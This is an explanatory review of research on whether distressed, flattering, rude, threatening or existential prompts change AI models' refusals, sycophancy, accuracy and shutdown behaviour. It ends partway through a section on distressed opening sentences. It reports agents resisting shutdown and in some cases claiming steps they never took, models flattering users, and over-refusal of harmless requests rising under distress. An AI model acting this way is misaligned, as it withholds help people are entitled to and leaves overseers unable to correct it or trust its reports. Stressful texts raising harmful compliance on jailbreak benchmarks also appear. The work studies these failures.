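# Do emotionally and philosophically intense prompts change how AI models behave on safety?

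## What counts as an intense prompt and which behaviours are measured

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer them as assistants, trained to refuse some requests, tell the truth and follow the people in charge of them, even when those people want to switch them off. Users plead with these assistants, flatter them, threaten them and confide in them, and some ask them whether they are conscious.

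Some early research on intense prompts aimed to improve model performance. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) added sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to ordinary test questions and reported higher scores. Later safety studies tested whether emotional or philosophical pressure gets a model to help with something harmful, agree with something false or resist shutdown.

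### One request in five wordings

In the neutral version, a tenant writes to an assistant, "My landlord has kept my deposit. How do I get it back?" The other four versions add one sentence before this request and leave its wording unchanged.

| Wording | Sentence placed before the request |
|---|---|
| Neutral | None |
| Distressed | I've been crying since this morning and I can't think straight. |
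| Flattering | You explain the law better than any solicitor I've ever paid. |
| Appealing to dignity | I'm a human being and I deserve as serious an answer as anyone with money. |
| Existential | They are going to delete you tonight, and this may be the last thing you write. |

The distressed and flattering versions both use emotional framing, which is wording that adds feeling (distress, praise, anger, urgency) to a request without changing what the user asks for. Psychologists map feelings on two dimensions, valence (how pleasant) and arousal (how intense). Distress is unpleasant and high in arousal, and *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in that sense when it adds distress to plain requests. An appeal to dignity invokes the worth or moral status of the user, as in the table, or of the model. Existential framing raises the model's own nature, consciousness, survival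 or end. It need not be emotional, as when a student calmly asks whether a language model could be conscious.

Real messages mix these. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,298 messages meant to draw out agreement, each with an assigned tactic such as flattery, hostility or emotional pressure. They then gave a sample, without the labels, to two automated checkers. Both checkers spotted the assigned tactic in 75.7% of the sampled messages, but both judged it the main tactic in only 23.3%. An effect that a study attributes to flattery may therefore be partly due to something else in the message.

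The five answers can differ in tone, but they should give the same law and the same steps for recovering the deposit. A good reply to the crying tenant might open with a kind word and use shorter sentences, which is not a safety failure. A change in what the model will help with, or in what it asserts as true, may be a failure, depending on whether the added sentence gave the model relevant information. A manipulation-resistance evaluation tests whether a model keeps to its standards when a user applies emotional or social pressure.

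### The outcomes

The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that receive substantive help. Over-refusal means not giving a substantive answer to a harmless request. A distressed user can get sympathy but no answer, which Miao and colleagues count as a refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes an automated check that looks for direct refusals with phrases such as "I'm sorry, I can't do that", so it could miss replies that offer only sympathy. The paper also has a finer scale, from 1 for a direct answer to 5 for a reply that refuses even safe, related requests or scolds the user.

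Models that refuse more harmless prompts do not reliably comply with fewer harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 openly available models and found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of harmless prompts and complied with 29.71% of harmful ones. Airavata-7B refused 40.70% and complied with 11.70%, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both.

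These are mostly small, older models, and a trade-off can still appear when a developer moves from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that over-refusal fell to 0%, from 0.09% for Claude Opus 5, while the share of harmful requests that met a harmless response also fell, from 96.34% to 94.67%. (Both comparisons are for the model without its usual product instructions.)

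Emotional wording can change how often a model refuses harmless requests (over-refusal) while barely changing how often it complies with harmful ones. When Miao and colleagues added distress to requests put to Qwen3-8B, over-refusal rose from 5.73% to 22.92%, while harmful compliance rose from zero to 0.52%. An experiment with only harmful requests would have missed the rise in over-refusal.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose three conditions. The user must give a cue, such as a belief or a self-image; the reply must shift towards it; and the shift must compromise factual grounding, needed correction or honest uncertainty. Warmth alone does not meet the last condition, so telling the tenant "that sounds exhausting" is fine. It would be sycophantic to say "you are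 completely in the right" before anyone has mentioned the state of the flat.

In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Of the experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviours qualify, especially softened feedback and a deferential tone. Benchmark results also depend on which behaviour is tested. Google's Gemini is the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals and the least sycophantic on one that tests validation in personal advice, so a sycophancy rate means little without a description of the test.

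Task accuracy is the share of questions with known answers, for instance in mathematics or medicine, that the model gets right. It can stay the same while sycophancy rises, because a model that solves a problem correctly when given only the question may still endorse a user's wrong solution.

Whether a model obeys a shutdown instruction depends on what it does, since it can comply after protesting or stall after agreeing. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study agents, which are models that can operate software. They count self-preservation whenever an agent acts to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, and they make no claim about intent. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise uses "self" to mean the agent's operational role, without implying consciousness. In 43% of the self-preservation cases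 that Zhang and colleagues found, the agent appeared to comply in conversation but, according to the log of its actions, never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken.

### How tone can matter without feeling

The most likely explanation is the way developers train these models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, describe two stages. Developers first train a model to predict the next words in a very large body of mostly human writing. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that tracks frustration predicts better. Developers then train the model to write as a particular character, the helpful assistant. They cannot give guidance for every situation, and where they give none, the model falls back on patterns of human behaviour from the first stage. Anthropic's *Emotion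 concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the same work, adds that the emotion-related patterns inside the model come from the first stage, while the second changes when they become active. When a model moves away from its assistant character over a conversation, researchers call this persona drift.

Ratings are used in the second stage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some of those signals come from people, so if people tend to prefer soothing or agreeable answers, such answers become more common. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It began withdrawing that version three days later because the model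 flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company thinks the votes, along with other changes made at the same time, probably amplified the problem.

Human ratings modestly favour agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded answers from three collections of human preferences. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

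Automated raters may also make models more likely to agree inappropriately. The same team trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using scoring instructions that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than versions trained using instructions that played down those values.

A model would not need to feel anything for an emotional prompt to change its behaviour. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that human text contains the relations among fear, anger, joy and shame, and a model that compresses the text may inherit them. Sofroniew and colleagues found internal patterns for emotion concepts that influence what Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes. They call the result "functional emotions" and stress that it does not imply subjective experience. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes even that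 term, because the patterns alter output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. Whether any model feels anything is an open question, but researchers can count refusals without answering it.

### Controls and judges

Showing that tone caused a change requires a matched control, a prompt of similar length and content that lacks only the feature under test. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*. They had a model write one emotional sentence, telling it not to alter the question's numbers, scope, difficulty or facts. They then put that sentence before the question and compared accuracy with and without it. The emotional prompt is also longer, however, so a stricter control would add a neutral sentence of the same length, such as one about a kitchen table.

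*TEMPER* (2026) instead rewrites whole mathematics problems in emotional language, which risks changing the problem itself. To check for this, *TEMPER* used a model that never saw the original to turn the emotional version back into neutral prose. This restored much of the accuracy lost on the emotional version, which suggests that the loss came from the style rather than from garbled facts. Studies that threaten the model itself usually use a milder threat as the control. Zhang and colleagues, for example, keep the scenario but replace deletion with a restriction.

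Studies often produce too many answers for people to score, so most use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. Al Hasan and Biswas needed about 14.3 million judgements. How far a judge can be trusted depends on what it is scoring. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different developers and found that the choice of judge barely affected measurements of over-refusal but substantially affected those of harmful compliance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that their judge matched the majority human label on 275 of 299 items.

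A judge can easily mistake an answer's tone for its intent. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) explicitly tells its judge to grade what an answer tries to do about a shutdown and to disregard its warmth, so a polite attempt at delay counts as resistance and a sentimental farewell does not. Graders also differ in strictness. Anthropic's graders flagged some replies that discouraged drug use because the replies also contained procedural detail. Rates from two studies are therefore seldom comparable. Comparisons within one study are safer, provided that the emotional wording does not sway the judge, which is itself a language model.

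### Reading the numbers

Suppose, with invented figures, that two models each receive 1,000 harmful requests in neutral wording and the same 1,000 with a distressed sentence added.

| | Helped, neutral | Helped, distressed | Difference | Relative change | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 (2%) | 40 (4%) | 2 percentage points | +100% | 2.04 |
| Model B | 500 (50%) | 520 (52%) | 2 percentage points | +4% | 1.08 |

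A percentage-point change is the difference between two percentages. Both models changed by two points, or 20 extra harmful answers. Relative change divides that difference by the starting rate, so the same 20 answers are a 100% increase for Model A and a 4% increase for Model B. The odds ratio compares odds, which are the number of requests helped divided by the number not helped. Model A's odds went from 20/980 to 40/960, so its odds ratio is the second divided by the first, or 2.04. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. When outcomes are rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates, but at higher rates the two measures differ. An odds ratio of 2.04 would take Model B from 50% to about 67%, while doubling its rate would take it to 100%.

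Reporting relative improvement can make a small effect look large. Li, Wang and colleagues reported a relative improvement of 115% on a set of hard tasks called BIG-Bench, scored so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert. Adding their emotional sentences to ordinary prompts raised the average score from 10.16 to 10.61, or to 11.92 if one picks the best sentence for each task afterwards. The average more than doubled only with machine-written prompts, from 2.39 to 5.20, which is still close to random guessing.

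### Activations, directions and steering

Some studies examine the model's internal state. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Its activations at a given moment can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. An activation direction is a direction in that space that corresponds to a concept or tendency, such as fear or refusal. To find the direction for an emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write stories about characters who felt it, averaged the activations over those stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs* compares the resulting patterns to rulers, because they can be used to measure how strongly the model represents an emotion such as fear at a given point in a text.

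Measuring a model's internal state along a direction shows only that two things go together. To test for cause, researchers steer the model by adding or removing the direction while it runs. Steering changes the state *h* to *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α sets the strength and sign of the change. Any such change can disturb a model, so the fair comparison is with a change of the same size in a random direction. When Miao and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along a group of directions linked to refusal, its over-refusal rate rose from 18.23% to 32.81%. Steering along a random group of directions raised it to 22.40%.

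## Benchmark experiments on emotional wording and reasoning accuracy

In 2023, Li and colleagues wrote eleven sentences meant to make models more accurate and added each one to the end of ordinary test questions, a method they called EmotionPrompt. They based the sentences on psychological theories of how people monitor themselves, build confidence and reappraise difficulties. Some sentences raise the stakes or cast doubt ("You'd better be sure"), and others encourage ("Take pride in your work and give it your best").

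Not all eleven are purely emotional. One only asks for a confidence score between 0 and 1. Another mentions the user's career but also asks for a confidence score and a short explanation of the main reasons. It did best on the harder of the two task sets, but asking a model to explain its answer could help without any emotional wording, so the result is weak evidence that emotional wording helps.

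The team tested six models, from Flan-T5-Large, which has 780 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to GPT-4. The easier task set, Instruction Induction, has 24 tasks, including extracting the first letter of a word and adding two numbers. The harder set has 21 BIG-Bench tasks, including spotting logical fallacies and solving language puzzles.

### Where the gains of 8% and 115% came from

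Li and colleagues reported a relative gain of 8% on Instruction Induction, in addition to the 115% on BIG-Bench. Both figures match the gains calculated by picking the best of the eleven emotional sentences after seeing the scores. With human-written prompts and no worked examples, the average Instruction Induction score was 51.65 without an emotional sentence, 55.24 with the best one, and 51.98 averaged over all eleven. On that average, some models did worse with emotional sentences. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, fell from 80.75 to 78.96, while Vicuna rose from 44.91 to 50.56.

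The 115% is the mean of a 17% gain with human-written prompts and a 213% gain with machine-written ones. With the machine-written prompts, the best sentences raised the score from 2.39 to 7.47, so most of the 115% comes from a gain of about five points.

The team also ran TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, designed to draw out common misconceptions. Two models trained for the task scored the answers, one for truthfulness and the other for informativeness. Li and colleagues reported average improvements of 19% in truthfulness and 12% in informativeness. These figures match the gains in percentage points if one picks the best sentence separately for each model and each measure. For ChatGPT, the sentence that raised informativeness most, from 53% to 94%, lowered truthfulness from 75% to 61%. Averaged over all eleven sentences and the three models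 tested, truthfulness rose by about 3 points and informativeness fell by about 5.

TruthfulQA answers are scored for both truth and informativeness because a model can avoid saying anything false by saying almost nothing. Vicuna seems to have done this. Without an emotional sentence in the prompt, the judges rated 77% of its answers true and 32% informative. With a sentence questioning whether that was its final answer and suggesting another look, they rated all of its answers true and none informative. Such empty answers to harmless questions count as over-refusal.

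In a separate test, 106 people, most of them students, rated GPT-4's answers to 30 questions. They rated answers to emotional prompts 10.9% higher on average. In one of the two cases where the answer to the emotional prompt did worse, it used "completely" and "will not" where the answer to the plain prompt used "generally". Li and colleagues suggest that stressing a question's importance may make a model's language less hedged, which would be a drawback if the answer were wrong.

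A follow-up, *NegativePrompt* (2024), tried negative emotional sentences for the same purpose. Combining several sentences based on the same psychological theory generally did not improve results further.

### What chance can do with 15 questions

Most of the tasks Li and colleagues used had 100 test items, but a few had far fewer. Picking out the cause in a pair of sentences had 25 items, naming what several objects have in common had 16, and rephrasing a sentence formally had 15. With so few items, adding a sentence that has no effect to the prompt can appear to produce a large relative gain by chance.

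Suppose a model gets 6 of 15 questions right with a neutral prompt, or 40%. A researcher then adds a useless sentence, so the model still has a 40% chance on each question. The chance of exactly *k* correct answers is

P(*k*) = 15! / (*k*! (15 − *k*)!) × 0.4^*k* × 0.6^(15 − *k*)

Adding up the terms from *k* = 8 to 15 gives a 21% chance of eight or more correct answers. A paper would report eight correct answers instead of six as a 33% relative gain. The last column of the table shows what happens if the researcher tries eleven useless sentences and keeps the best.

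| Correct answers with the useless sentence | Relative gain over 6 of 15 | Chance for one sentence | Chance for the best of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | at least 33% | 21% | 93% |
| 9 or more | at least 50% | 10% | 67% |
| 10 or more | at least 67% | 3% | 32% |

These probabilities are upper limits because the calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard and that each sentence's results are independent. In practice, a model gets some questions right and others wrong whatever the wording. Even so, a 50% gain from the best of eleven sentences on 15 questions would be weak evidence that any of them improves accuracy. A low starting score would inflate the relative gain further.

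Chance gains are much smaller on a test with more questions. With 1,319 questions and the same 40% starting point, if none of the eleven sentences had any real effect, the best would typically score about 42% by chance, a relative gain of 5%.

The averages in the EmotionPrompt paper cover many tasks and six models, so lucky and unlucky results on the smallest tasks partly cancel out. Averaging over more tasks does not remove the bias from picking the best sentence afterwards, because the best of eleven scores can never be lower than their average.

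The Fortune article *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, by Quiroz-Gutierrez, describes a small Penn State experiment on rudeness with GPT-4o. The model scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones, a difference of two questions out of 50.

### Praise and threats on frontier models

In *Sticks and Stones*, a paper at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, Joshi, Sharma and colleagues ran a test large enough to detect quite small effects. They started from research on sycophancy, which suggests that praise should lower accuracy, and research on stress, which suggests that threats should. They set four hypotheses in advance, then ran 28,000 trials on five of the most capable models of 2026, using four reasoning benchmarks. The wording was positive in 12,000 trials, negative in 12,000 and neutral in 4,000. The emotional wording had three levels of intensity.

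The team compared answers to the same question under different wordings because questions vary in difficulty. In this experiment, which question was asked accounted for about half of the variation in whether an answer was right, so praise would have looked helpful if the positive prompts had happened to come with easier questions.

The models answered 88.9% of questions correctly with neutral wording. Accuracy under positive and negative wording differed by 0.04 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to +0.42. Any difference between praise and threats is therefore probably smaller than half a point, well below the 2 to 5 points that earlier work on sycophancy and stress had reported for comparable tasks. Joshi and colleagues got the same estimate whether they compared overall averages, compared each question with itself under different wording, or fitted a statistical model that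 gives every question and every language model its own starting level.

The comparison with neutral wording is less clear. Accuracy was 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points lower with both kinds of emotional wording. If wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02). But the experiment tested several hypotheses, which makes it likelier that one will look significant by luck. After a Holm correction, which adjusts for this, the p-value was about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A small loss of accuracy is still quite plausible. The experiment had only 4,000 neutral trials, so it could measure this loss less precisely than the difference between praise and threats.

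If the loss is real, emotion may not be the cause, since any irrelevant extra sentence might distract a model. Joshi and colleagues added a control with distracting but unemotional text, and the results favoured distraction as the explanation. However, they added this control after seeing the main result and label it exploratory, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the finding.

Joshi and colleagues also say that the original gains of 8% to 115% rested on 13 to 20 items, which is too harsh because most of the EmotionPrompt tasks used 100. Their result is still good evidence that emotional sentences do not improve current models. It cannot show that Vicuna gained nothing in 2023, when much lower scores left more room to improve. From a starting score of 88.9%, even a perfect score would be a relative gain of only about 12%.

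### Six emotions on six benchmarks

Averages over several benchmarks could hide an effect on one type of question. Zhao and colleagues looked at six types of question separately. Before each question, they placed a short sentence that expressed happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. A typical one for sadness was "I feel like crying over this mess." They tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, with randomness in the models' answers turned off.

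| Benchmark | What it tests | Effect of an emotional sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | Very close to the neutral score |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | Very close to the neutral score |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a short passage | Small shifts |
| OpenBookQA | Common-sense multiple choice | Small shifts, mostly downwards |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied difficult reasoning | Occasional drops, depending on model and emotion |
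| SocialIQA | Everyday social situations | Largest spread, in both directions |

SocialIQA tests whether a model can predict what people in a short scene are likely to want, feel or do next. A user's outburst just before the scene could easily affect how a model interprets it, but could not affect arithmetic in the same way. Still, the same emotion improved one model's accuracy and reduced another's, so these results don't give users a rule they could apply.

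On MedQA, the team also varied the intensity of each emotion, for example from "I am angry" to "very angry" to "extremely angry". Stronger wording lowered accuracy slightly on average, but the decline wasn't steady, and no model's accuracy collapsed at the extreme level. Mild wording is therefore a less likely explanation for why the main experiment found little effect.

GPT-4o wrote the emotional sentences, and real people may express themselves differently, so four graduate students wrote their own versions for 250 MedQA questions, of which 219 had a usable answer key. Qwen3-14B scored about the same with the students' sentences as with GPT-4o's. This check is weaker than the others because it used only one model and each question changes the accuracy score by almost half a percentage point.

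For mathematics, Zhao and colleagues also moved the emotional sentence to the middle or end of the question, which made little difference. Paraphrasing the question itself lowered accuracy much more. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the six emotions, in per cent, and includes a fourth model, GPT-OSS.

| Model | Plain question | Emotional sentence in front | Question paraphrased |
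|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.97 | 94.62 to 95.42 | 88.36 to 93.47 |
| GPT-OSS | 94.67 | 92.87 to 94.90 | 86.96 to 92.19 |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.00 | 94.62 to 95.12 | 87.18 to 93.32 |
| Qwen3 | 93.93 | 93.74 to 94.15 | 86.66 to 92.65 |

The largest drop from an added sentence was 1.8 points, for GPT-OSS with anger. Every paraphrased version scored below the plain question, and surprise had the largest drops for all four models, at 6.6 to 7.8 points. The comparison lacks a neutral paraphrase, so it is hard to tell how much of this comes from emotion. Rewording can also garble a problem, but *TEMPER* checked for that and still found a loss that seems to come from style. Together the two studies suggest that emotional wording may matter more when it is part of the problem itself than when it is in a separate sentence.

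Zhao and colleagues think their near-zero averages hide gains on some questions and losses on others. They built EmotionRL, a small network that chooses an emotion for each question, to take advantage of these differences. They first ran every training question with all six emotional sentences and recorded which versions the model answered correctly. They then trained the network to predict good choices from a numerical summary of the question's meaning. In training, an emotion that led to a correct answer carried about 2.7 times the weight of one that led to a wrong answer. If all six succeeded or all six failed, they carried equal weight, so the network could not learn from that question which emotion to choose. Most questions in the mathematics test must be of this kind, because accuracy there was near 95%.

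EmotionRL matched or beat the average of the six fixed emotions on all five benchmarks where the team tried it. That average is a fairly weak baseline. Always using the emotion that did best on the training questions might match or beat it too, so the result is only modest evidence that particular questions suit particular emotions.

These experiments used one short sentence, one question and one answer. Zhao and colleagues warn that effects could be larger in longer conversations or when safety is at stake.

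### Rudeness in philosophy and law

Questions that call for interpretation may be more sensitive to tone, and some evidence beyond SocialIQA supports this. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the polite and rude openings from the 50-question Penn State experiment to 1,446 questions in six subjects. The rude opening calls the model a "poor creature" and asks whether it even knows how to solve the question. The team tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, and ran every version of every question ten times.

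The rude prompts did not do better this time. In anatomy, astronomy and biology, tone made no statistically significant difference for any model. In philosophy, GPT-4o mini scored 3.1 points higher with neutral prompts than with very rude ones, and Llama 4 Scout scored 3.2 points higher. Llama also scored 1.9 points higher with neutral prompts in law. GPT-4o mini also lost 2.1 points in philosophy when the prompt was very polite. Tone had no significant effect on Gemini in any subject.

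In total, four of the 54 comparisons were significant, and the team did not correct for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, chance alone would produce two or three. The philosophy result is more believable than this count suggests, because two models from different companies lost about the same amount of accuracy. When Cai and colleagues pooled the three humanities subjects, the effect of rudeness disappeared for GPT-4o mini but remained for Llama, at 1.9 points with an interval from 0.7 to 3.1.

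The prompts also required a single-letter answer with no explanation. The experiment therefore cannot show whether writing out its reasoning first would help a model recover from a distracting opening or make it focus more on the insult.

### Tone in coding, and who does the scoring

Two Google researchers, Jagannathan and Mirchandani (2026), found larger effects in programming. In *Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior*, they tested models including Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen 3.5 and CodeGemma with rude, polite, threatening, sarcastic and neutral prompts. Neutral prompts produced the highest average correctness, 5.88 on a scale from 1 to 10. The other results are relative changes, and the third column below converts the changes in correctness into points on that scale.

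| Tone | Change in correctness | In points out of 10 | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | −9.0% | about −0.5 | Sycophancy up 82.5% |
| Polite | −4.7% | about −0.3 | Sycophancy up 36.4% |
| Threatening | −1.5% | about −0.1 | Defensiveness up 52.9% |

Sarcasm lowered scores modestly, by about half a point. The increases in sycophancy are large in percentage terms, but on a ten-point scale a rise of 82.5% could mean a change from 1.2 to 2.2 or from 4 to 7.3.

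The scoring method may explain part of the difference from the benchmark studies. A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong regardless of the text around it. With a mark out of ten, a rater could mark code down a little because a sarcastic prompt drew a joking or apologetic reply, even if the code works equally well. *Emotional Framing as a Control Channel* also found neutral prompts generally the most reliable, but it has a similar problem. Its grading scheme combines accuracy with coherence, depth, language and creativity, so a change in style alone can change the score.

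Sarcasm may also lower correctness for a reason that has little to do with emotion. A sarcastic user often says the opposite of what they mean, and a model that takes the words literally will write the wrong program. That would fit the table, where sarcasm reduced correctness six times as much as threats did.

In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had five openly available models write roughly 180,000 pieces of code. They ran the code and counted an answer as correct only if it passed every test, so the scores did not depend on a rater's impression. The tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults from real software projects. The team compared a plain request with eight persuasive ones, including flattery, an appeal to friendship and two versions of pressure. In the pressure prompts, the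 user demanded the work, said they would be watching or reviewing it, and warned of very negative consequences for the model.

Pressure was associated with less correct and less secure code. The team measured security with a program that scans code for known weaknesses. This is some of the best evidence that tone can affect technical work, because the results don't depend on a rater's taste. Distraction from the extra text doesn't seem to fully explain the effect either, since the pressure, flattering and friendly prompts are all several times longer than the plain request, yet pressure stood out among them.

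The models answered most prompts three times, but the statistical tests used only the first run, so the experiment is somewhat smaller than the total suggests. This hardly matters on LiveCodeBench, where the measurements changed by only about 1% on average between runs. On SWE-bench they changed by about 27%, so a small difference between tones on real software faults could easily be noise.

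## Controlled trials of distress and refusals

Emotional wording hardly changes how many benchmark questions a current model answers correctly. It could affect refusals more, because whether to help with a risky request depends partly on who is asking and why, and a user's distress can be relevant to both.

### Stressful texts before harmful requests

In *FreakOut-LLM*, Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stressful text makes models comply with more harmful requests. They gave ten models 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of plainly harmful requests, without disguising or rewording them. In most trials, they put a text of about 200 tokens (words or word fragments) in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message.

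The five stressful texts are first-person scenes full of physical sensations: a combat ambush, a military patrol in the desert, a hurricane, a home invasion and a car crash. Six relaxing texts describe places such as a tropical beach. The two neutral texts are about two-chamber legislatures and how to use a vacuum cleaner. A classifier, a model trained to label answers as harmful or not, then scored each answer without seeing the text that came before it.

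| Text before the request | Answers | Harmful answers | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,200 | 94 | 1.81% |
| Neutral | 10,400 | 164 | 1.58% |
| Relaxing | 31,200 | 501 | 1.61% |
| Stressful | 26,000 | 679 | 2.61% |

Stressful text raised harmful compliance by 65% compared with neutral text. That is a rise of 1.03 percentage points, or about one extra harmful answer per hundred harmful requests. Over 26,000 requests, models gave 679 harmful answers instead of the roughly 410 expected at the neutral rate. Compared with no text, the rise was 0.8 points. Relaxing texts did no better than neutral ones, so the trial provides no evidence that a soothing system prompt makes a model safer.

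Harmful compliance rose significantly on five of the ten models when neutral text was replaced with stressful text. Qwen3-8B had the largest rise, from 1.25% to 3.77%. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rates, rising from 6.44% to 8.69%. Mistral Medium 3.1 went from 0.87% to 2.27%, Command R7B from 1.83% to 3.15%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 0.77% to 1.65%. The paper gives full rates only for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the rates for the other three are calculated from its odds ratios and percentage-point changes.

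The other five models had no significant change. Grok 4.1 Fast went from 1.54% to 2.50% and Gemma 3 12B from 2.50% to 3.23%. These rises are about as large as Gemini's but harder to tell from chance. The last three hardly ever gave a harmful answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 2 in 1,040 trials with neutral text (0.19%) and 11 in 2,600 with stressful text (0.42%). GPT-5-mini went from 0.19% to 0.27%, and Phi-4 fell from 0.19% to 0.15%. These counts are too small to show that the three models resist stress. For example, the 95% interval for Claude Haiku's odds ratio runs from 0.49 to 9.96.

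The split between five significant and five non-significant results is tentative. With a Holm correction for the ten separate tests, Qwen3-8B's result would stay significant, Mistral's would be borderline, and the other three would no longer be significant. The direction of the changes is more persuasive, since harmful compliance rose in nine of the ten models.

### How firm is the stress effect?

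The statistical tests treat the stressful condition as 26,000 separate trials, but the comparison uses only five stressful texts and two neutral ones. If the passage about legislatures made models unusually cautious, repeating it thousands of times would not reveal that.

The six relaxing texts can be grouped with the two neutral ones, since none of them is stressful. In the five open models, which anyone can download, the five short stressful texts led to harmful compliance rates between 3.23% and 4.19%, while the eight neutral and relaxing texts led to rates between 1.96% and 2.73%. If the kind of text made no difference, the five stressful texts would have the five highest rates about once in 1,300 tries.

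That is good evidence that these five texts affect open models, but stress may not be the reason. All five describe physical danger, and several describe violence. A model that matches its output to a war scene might produce more dangerous content whether or not the scene is upsetting. Violence alone can't explain the result, because the hurricane and the car crash had similar effects to the home invasion. A better control would describe the same events in the flat style of an incident report. The relaxing texts are also more pleasant and less arousing than the stressful ones, so the trial can't separate the effects of valence and arousal.

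Every condition uses the same 520 AdvBench requests, which keeps the comparison fair, but a few dozen borderline requests could account for most of the extra harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also reports that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar collection, resemble one another more than three times as closely as they resemble real user messages. The figure of one extra harmful answer per hundred may therefore not hold for real users' harmful requests.

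Kuznetsov and colleagues also ran a regression that accounts for differences between models. It gives an odds ratio of 1.37 for stressful text, lower than the 1.67 in the main analysis, mostly because the two ratios use different baselines. The 1.67 compares stressful text with neutral text in all ten models. The 1.37 compares stressful text with no text, covers only the five open models and includes longer versions of some texts. Neutral text has an odds ratio of 0.89 in the same regression, so the ratio for stressful against neutral text is 1.37 / 0.89, or about 1.54, which is slightly below the main estimate.

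Scoring errors matter more when harmful answers are this rare. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked the same HarmBench classifier against human labels on 596 answers, nearly half of them harmful. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. When only 2% of answers are harmful, false alarms could make up a much larger share of the flags. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless answers, it would add about one percentage point to the measured rate of harmful answers, as much as the whole stress effect.

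Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than absolute rates, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) concludes about its own automated judges. The comparisons would still be misleading if stressful texts made models write more dramatically about danger and the classifier flagged the drama as harmful. People could check this by reading the 843 answers that the classifier flagged after stressful and neutral texts.

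The team also tried to measure the emotional effect of the texts with five psychological questionnaires, covering anxiety, depression, stress and resilience. They calculated how probable each model made answers such as "never" or "always" after each question, rather than asking it to fill in the questionnaires. They treated the result as a measure of how closely the model's output matched distress, without implying that it felt any. The method needs access to these probabilities, so it covers only the five open models.

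Across 22 versions of the texts, all five questionnaire scores correlated strongly with harmful compliance (absolute correlations of at least 0.70). Much of this correlation reflects the gap between stressful and other texts, which the main result had already shown. Among the ten stressful versions, the published depression scores had almost no correlation with harmful compliance (about −0.1). Of the five scenes, the military patrol had the highest average stress score but the lowest harmful compliance rate. The questionnaires therefore add little evidence that an emotion-like state caused the extra harmful answers.

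### A distressed sentence before harmless requests

Miao and colleagues, whose trial included harmless requests, put the distress in the user's message. They wrote 48 pairs of opening sentences, each with a distressed version and a calm version that serves as the matched control. For example, "My stomach feels knotted with anxiety while I describe this" is paired with "My stomach feels at ease while I describe this".

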